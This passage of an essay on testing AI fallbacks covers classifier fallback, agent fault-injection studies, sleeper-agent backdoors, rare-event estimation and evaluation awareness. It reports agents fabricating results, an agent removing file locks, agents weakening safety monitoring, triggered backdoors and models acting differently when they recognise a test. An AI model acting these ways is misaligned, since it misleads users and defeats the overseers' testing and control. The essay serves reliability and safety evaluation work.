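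Outsiders would also struggle to detect the weakening by experiment. If it lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 70%, a tester needs about 290 questions for the weakened model and another 290 for a version known to be unaffected to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If only a tenth of the questions set off the safeguard, the overall difference shrinks to one percentage point, and the tester needs more than 25,000 questions for each version. Most outsiders also could not use Mythos 5, the unaffected version.

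### What outside evaluators measured

Visible fallbacks can still distort a test if the evaluator doesn't record which model answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, logged the switch separately from the answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that in the API, once a conversation has switched to the weaker model, later answers from that model carry no switch marker, and they recommend checking the usage record for every answer.

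The evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and with those questions counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus's answers and 55.56% without them, so Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its other questions set off the classifiers.

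Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because the tests contain far more science than ordinary traffic. The pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 22.8% for tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% for tasks where Opus took over. The switch may not account for the whole gap, since the flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with.

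The score with fallbacks measures what a customer receives, and the score on Fable's own answers is closer to what the model can do. An evaluator should publish both scores, along with the share of questions that fell back and the date of the test, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

### When the classifier fails

If the weaker model is overloaded or over its usage limit, Anthropic's API returns a refusal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what happens when the classifier is overloaded, slow or down. OpenAI reports a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both of GPT-5.3-Codex's checks but doesn't define the term. If it means the share of requests for which a check finishes, up to 1,000 requests in a million could go without a result.

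A service has three main options when the classifier gives no result:

| Response | Effect on attackers | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the stronger model answer | They get the stronger model without the check, and gain by overloading the classifier | None |
| Refuse | They get nothing | They lose the service |
| Send everything to the weaker model | They get only the weaker model | They get weaker answers, if it has enough capacity |

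If 5% of sessions normally fall back, the last option would multiply fallback traffic by 20, a surge like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance centre. The weaker model also relies on its own classifier, and if both classifiers run on the same servers, the fault may disable both.

Developers can test their choice on an isolated copy of the service. They can stop the classifier, slow it down, make it return errors or disable it on only some servers, then send a mix of harmless and known harmful requests. The main measurement is how many requests reach the stronger model without a result from the classifier. The tests should also cover recovery, when a backlog of unchecked requests may arrive at once.

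A classifier could also fail silently in the live service by passing everything as safe. Harmless traffic helps engineers detect a complete failure. A service with a million sessions a day and 50,000 fallbacks has about 35 fallbacks a minute, so engineers would notice within minutes if they stopped. It would be harder to notice if the classifier stopped recognising one rare kind of weapons request that it normally flags twice a day, because even a working classifier would flag none on about one day in seven. The company can do the equivalent of a proof test by regularly sending a known harmful request of each kind from a marked test account. A silent failure would last 12 hours on average before detection with one test a day, or about five minutes with one every ten minutes.

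## What carries over to tests of an AI model's own behaviour

When one AI model falls back to another, software outside both models makes the switch. But when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with tools such as files, databases and web services, many failures never trigger an outside switch. A database may return only half its rows, two instructions may conflict, or the program that supervises the agent may stop. The outcome then depends largely on how the model behaves.

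In one test in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000. The correct figure was $48,750. Reporting that some of the data seemed to be missing would have been a better fallback.

### What the model should do instead

An agent that can't finish its task properly can stop, ask somebody, or report what is missing. Some developers now write such rules down. Microsoft released a 37-page draft code on 14 September 2026 to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. It also may not resist shutdown or hide its reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry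 weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Tells Its AI Models Not to Hack Systems or Deceive People* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that the code ranks above users' preferences and any particular task. An instruction to finish a job no matter what would therefore not override it.

These rules need more detail before anyone can test them. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database when it loses permission to write. If it just stops, the records will be split between the old database and the new one. A testable rule would require the agent to make no further changes, leave its own permissions alone, list the records it has moved, and ask the database's owner what to do. The agent would also need a rule for when it can resume. If it may resume once the owner approves, the approval has to come from the owner, because a note in a file saying the owner has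 approved could be false, just as a satellite signal can be spoofed.

The rules should also cover lapses in supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Setting off the fallback on purpose

Testers can make an agent's tools fail whenever they like, because they control the software that handles every tool request. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment with real files, databases, a small web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks with known answers, each of which can be reached by a second route. Their software makes a chosen request fail in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a refused permission or a result with data missing. Some faults clear on half of all retries, while others persist however often the agent retries.

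They ran four agents a total of 2,100 times with faults and compared the final answers with the correct ones. A wrong or unsupported result counted as a fabrication. If the agent reported that the data were unavailable, or gave no result, that counted as an honest failure. The last column of the table follows from their figures:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Share of runs without a correct answer that ended in fabrication |
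|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

The last column is the closest to a probability of failure on demand, because an agent only needs to admit failure when it hasn't found the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it made up a result in about half the cases where it wasn't correct. A buyer who compared only how often the models were correct would miss this difference. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to them.

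The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs with incomplete data but only 15% of runs with a refused permission, where they usually failed honestly. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16% when it returned an explicit refusal.

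The 38% rate may be too low because some of those runs were not really demands. Of the 324 runs meant to have incomplete data, the fault never occurred in 17 and changed nothing in another 84. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate on real demands was about 56%.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured detection separately from recovery. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading, with at most one injected fault per run. The models recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. If false alarms were just as common when a value was wrong, the models actually detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

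An agent that receives an explicit error has much less to detect for itself, just as setting the drone's trigger flag skips the drone's own detection. A test suite made up of error messages will therefore make the fallback look better than it is.

Telling the agent to be careful did not fix this. When Kraishan added a line asking two models to check every result, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, though an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with incomplete data it was 38% before the instruction and 40% after.

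A second model that monitored the agent had a similar problem. Kaynar and colleagues combined it with code that checked the agent's figures against the tools' output, which cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. The monitor started only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. The code couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows that arrived. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same bad data cause both the agent and the check on it to fail.

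Retries have the same limit. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents in 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on some timeouts from 30% to 100%, but its success with out-of-date data stayed at 30–40%.

Whether a run counts as a pass can also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on tasks with a locked file rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, which makes sense if somebody locked the file by mistake. If the lock was deliberate, the same behaviour would break a rule like Microsoft's, and an agent would pass by honestly reporting that it could not complete the task. Testers should therefore include both kinds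 of lock and decide beforehand which obstacles the agent may remove.

These tests also need consistent scoring. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two AI models to sort the failures into detailed types, such as loops and drift from the goal, the models agreed on only 67% of runs. They agreed on 94% when they had just three outcomes to choose from and the correct answer to compare against.

The way an error reaches the agent may matter too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't compare ways of delivering the same error message. Some software retries a failed tool automatically, and some turns the error into a message for the model. The paper also cites an engineering report in which reminders worked worse as system instructions than as messages from the user. It describes AgentChaos, a benchmark in which faults injected into the connection to the model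 itself lower first-attempt success by up to 50 percentage points. Results from one set-up may therefore not apply to another. *SSCBench* (2026) addresses the wider question of when fault-injection tests of agents are valid evidence.

### Learned behaviour has no list of modes

A drone maker can list an autopilot's modes and the transitions between them because engineers wrote each one. A language model's developers can write down the behaviour they want, but the model's actual behaviour comes from training, so nobody has a complete list of what it might do or which inputs would cause it. Testers can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ different inputs just ten fragments long.

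In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a hidden trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model on examples that had made it misbehave could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that such models pass standard safety tests.

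The result shows that a good test record can't rule out this behaviour, though the researchers planted it and didn't show that it arises in ordinary training. Anyone who knew the trigger could set the behaviour off by typing a different year, but a tester who didn't know it would have to find it by luck or a targeted search.

Later research has made such searches more practical. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search of a reconstructed sleeper agent, a model that repeats a hostile phrase whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The search ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the behaviour. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search found prompts that asked this model to play an old-fashioned character,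 but they didn't set off the behaviour either.

Testers can use results like these to decide where to look, but the results don't prove there is a fault. The researchers also knew both triggers, so they could recognise when a result came close to one. Someone testing an unfamiliar model would have to decide whether a list of phrases about deployment meant anything.

### Cheap trials with repeated tasks

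Testers can run thousands of trials of a model at once, without waiting for suitable weather or a radio licence. Ruling out a failure probability of one in a million by the 3/*n* rule takes about three million trials without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. Trials of agents cost more because each can involve dozens of steps. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular service, because it would allow 1,000 failures a day if the service handled a billion daily requests.

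Kraishan's 374 trials with wrong values were not fully independent, because they reused the same 24 tasks and results on the same task tend to be similar. Allowing for this, Kraishan gives a 95% interval of 46% to 71% for the detection rate. If all the trials had been independent, the interval would have been about 54% to 64%. The 374 trials therefore provided roughly as much information as 57 independent ones. Adding new tasks would help much more than running the same tasks another thousand times.

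Language models also vary from run to run, because their software picks each word partly at random. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, agents reached the state of a fault-free run in 59.6% of trials. A tester who compared these trials with a single golden run might blame the timeout for the other 40%, although fault-free runs differed from each other almost as often. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

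### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to find by random testing, even when many trials can be run. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how likely such rare events are. They used small models and a simple target event, in which the model's top choice for the next word fragment was one particular rare fragment. The inputs came from fixed sources, such as English text or strings of hexadecimal digits. They ran about four billion inputs to measure the true probabilities and chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one example of most targets.

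They tried two approaches. The first was importance sampling, combined with a search for inputs that make the target more likely. The second, activation extrapolation, uses ordinary inputs. It records the scores the model uses to pick its next token, fits a statistical distribution to them, and calculates how often the target would score highest.

If *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate, the error score is

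*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the formula more heavily penalises underestimates, which give false reassurance. On two of the models, the average scores were 2.2 and 3.2 for the best importance sampling method, 3.8 and 4.9 for the best extrapolation method, and 6.5 and 6.9 for a constant guess. Even the best results were rough, since an estimate nearly five times too low would score 2.2.

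Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the failure, which is hard when the trigger is hidden. Extrapolation doesn't need such an input, but it relies on the model's scores on ordinary inputs to predict its rare behaviour, and a planted trigger might leave those scores unchanged.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting, which needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. For this simple target, that measure comes from the scores a language model's software calculates for every possible next fragment of text, including those it doesn't choose. The paper also reports that an assumption behind earlier extrapolation tends to produce overestimates for rare events, and proposes new scoring rules for judging the estimates.

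In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied harmful behaviour more complicated than producing a single word fragment, such as helping a user make dangerous chemicals. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that one attempt would produce the behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts, *p*, rises predictably as the set grows. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln *p* by a roughly constant factor.

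For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁹, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability will be 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of a million. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably never observe the behaviour, but could predict that some users would.

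The forecasts by Jones and colleagues worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Such forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones, so they can't account for an attacker who writes a new kind of prompt, or for a trigger so specific that no tested prompt resembles it.

### Models that can recognise a test

Operators at Jammertest know when the jamming will start, but their receivers don't have that information. A language model can sometimes detect from its input that it is in a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

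Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of demands when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, it fails only 0.2% of them and has a 55% chance of passing 299 in a row, compared with 5% if it recognised none. A tester who knew the 80% figure could bring the chance of a clean run back down to 5% by running about 1,500 trials. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem, because the absence of a test would in effect be a hidden trigger.

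In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, scoring 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so current ones may well score higher than 0.83.

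It is difficult to measure fairly how well a model recognises tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both this ability and how recognisable each test is, by comparing transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use. The model that had produced the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results, and changing it could reorder the ranking of models. Some models may therefore have been recognising another model's style of writing. Prompts chosen because they worked well on one model also performed close to chance on others, so a low score may mean only that the question was poorly worded.

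A model that recognises a test when asked might not do so unprompted, or might not change its behaviour when it does. It could also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the model's internal representation of being tested separately from what the model says.

A more direct test of a fallback is to present the same fault in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare what the agent does. If the agent breaks its rules in 0.2% of the obvious tests and 2% of the realistic ones, about 520 trials of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

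Testers can make the second version more convincing by using real material. Kaynar and colleagues let the operating system refuse access to a file instead of faking the error message. Mazumder and Lia record an agent's work with its real tools, then replay the recording with one response altered. This has a similar weakness to replayed jamming, since the recording covers only what the agent did the first time. When the agent does something new, their software sends the agent's later requests to the live tools. That keeps the test realistic, but testers then have to make sure the agent can't damage anything.

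Li and colleagues' benchmark works with many existing tests, so a tester could use it to find the ones most recognisable as tests, rewrite them and measure them again. But the next model may recognise a rewritten test that today's model does not.

### Evidence after a model update

Updating any software weakens the evidence from earlier tests of its fallback. Engineers can usually see which lines of an autopilot's code have changed, but retraining a language model may change millions or billions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether the fallback still works.

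Even related models can behave differently. Kraishan compared ordinary models with versions from the same family that reason at length before acting. In the Qwen family, the ordinary model treated the faulty result as a problem in 84.0% of trials, while the reasoning version did so in 67.5%. Across three families, the reasoning versions detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery.

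Kaynar and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. When they removed their agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The two results may be compatible, because Kraishan counted a fault as detected only if the agent wrote that something was wrong, so a model that worked around a fault without mentioning it would count as having missed it. In both cases, a change that a user might consider a mere setting greatly affected the results. The evidence therefore applies to a particular model with particular settings, prompts and tools.

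Evidence from an earlier version may count for little once a model has been retrained. In the worst-case calculation by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, the average failure probability rises from about 0.11 to about 0.51 if the assessor is only 50% sure, instead of 90%, that the new version is no worse. For a retrained model, 50% may be more realistic, and new trials are then far more useful than the old record.

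Because trials are cheap to run, a developer can rerun the whole suite after every change. The developer should keep some tests secret, since public ones may end up in a later model's training data. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 requires hidden test data for a similar reason, although it doesn't apply to generative AI. The developer should also repeat measurements of evaluation awareness, using prompts suited to the new model.

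### Which premises carry over

The methods for testing a drone's fallback rely on several premises, which hold to different degrees for an AI model:

| Premise | Does it carry over? | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has specified the right fallback | With changes | Turn general rules into specific conduct for each kind of fault, including when the agent may resume |
| Testers can set off the trigger at will | Yes for known tool faults, no for unknown triggers | Inject plausible wrong data as well as error messages, and check that each fault really occurred |
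| The modes are known in advance | No | Search for unexpected behaviour, and limit any claim to the conditions tested |
| Trials are cheap | Yes | Run thousands, but reserve money for long and realistic tasks |
| Trials are independent | With changes | Add new tasks before repeating old ones, and calculate uncertainty by task |
| The system behaves the same when tested | No | Compare obvious tests with realistic ones, and treat a clean result as weaker evidence |
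| Evidence survives an update | No, unless new tests support it | Rerun the suite after any change to the model, settings, prompts or tools |
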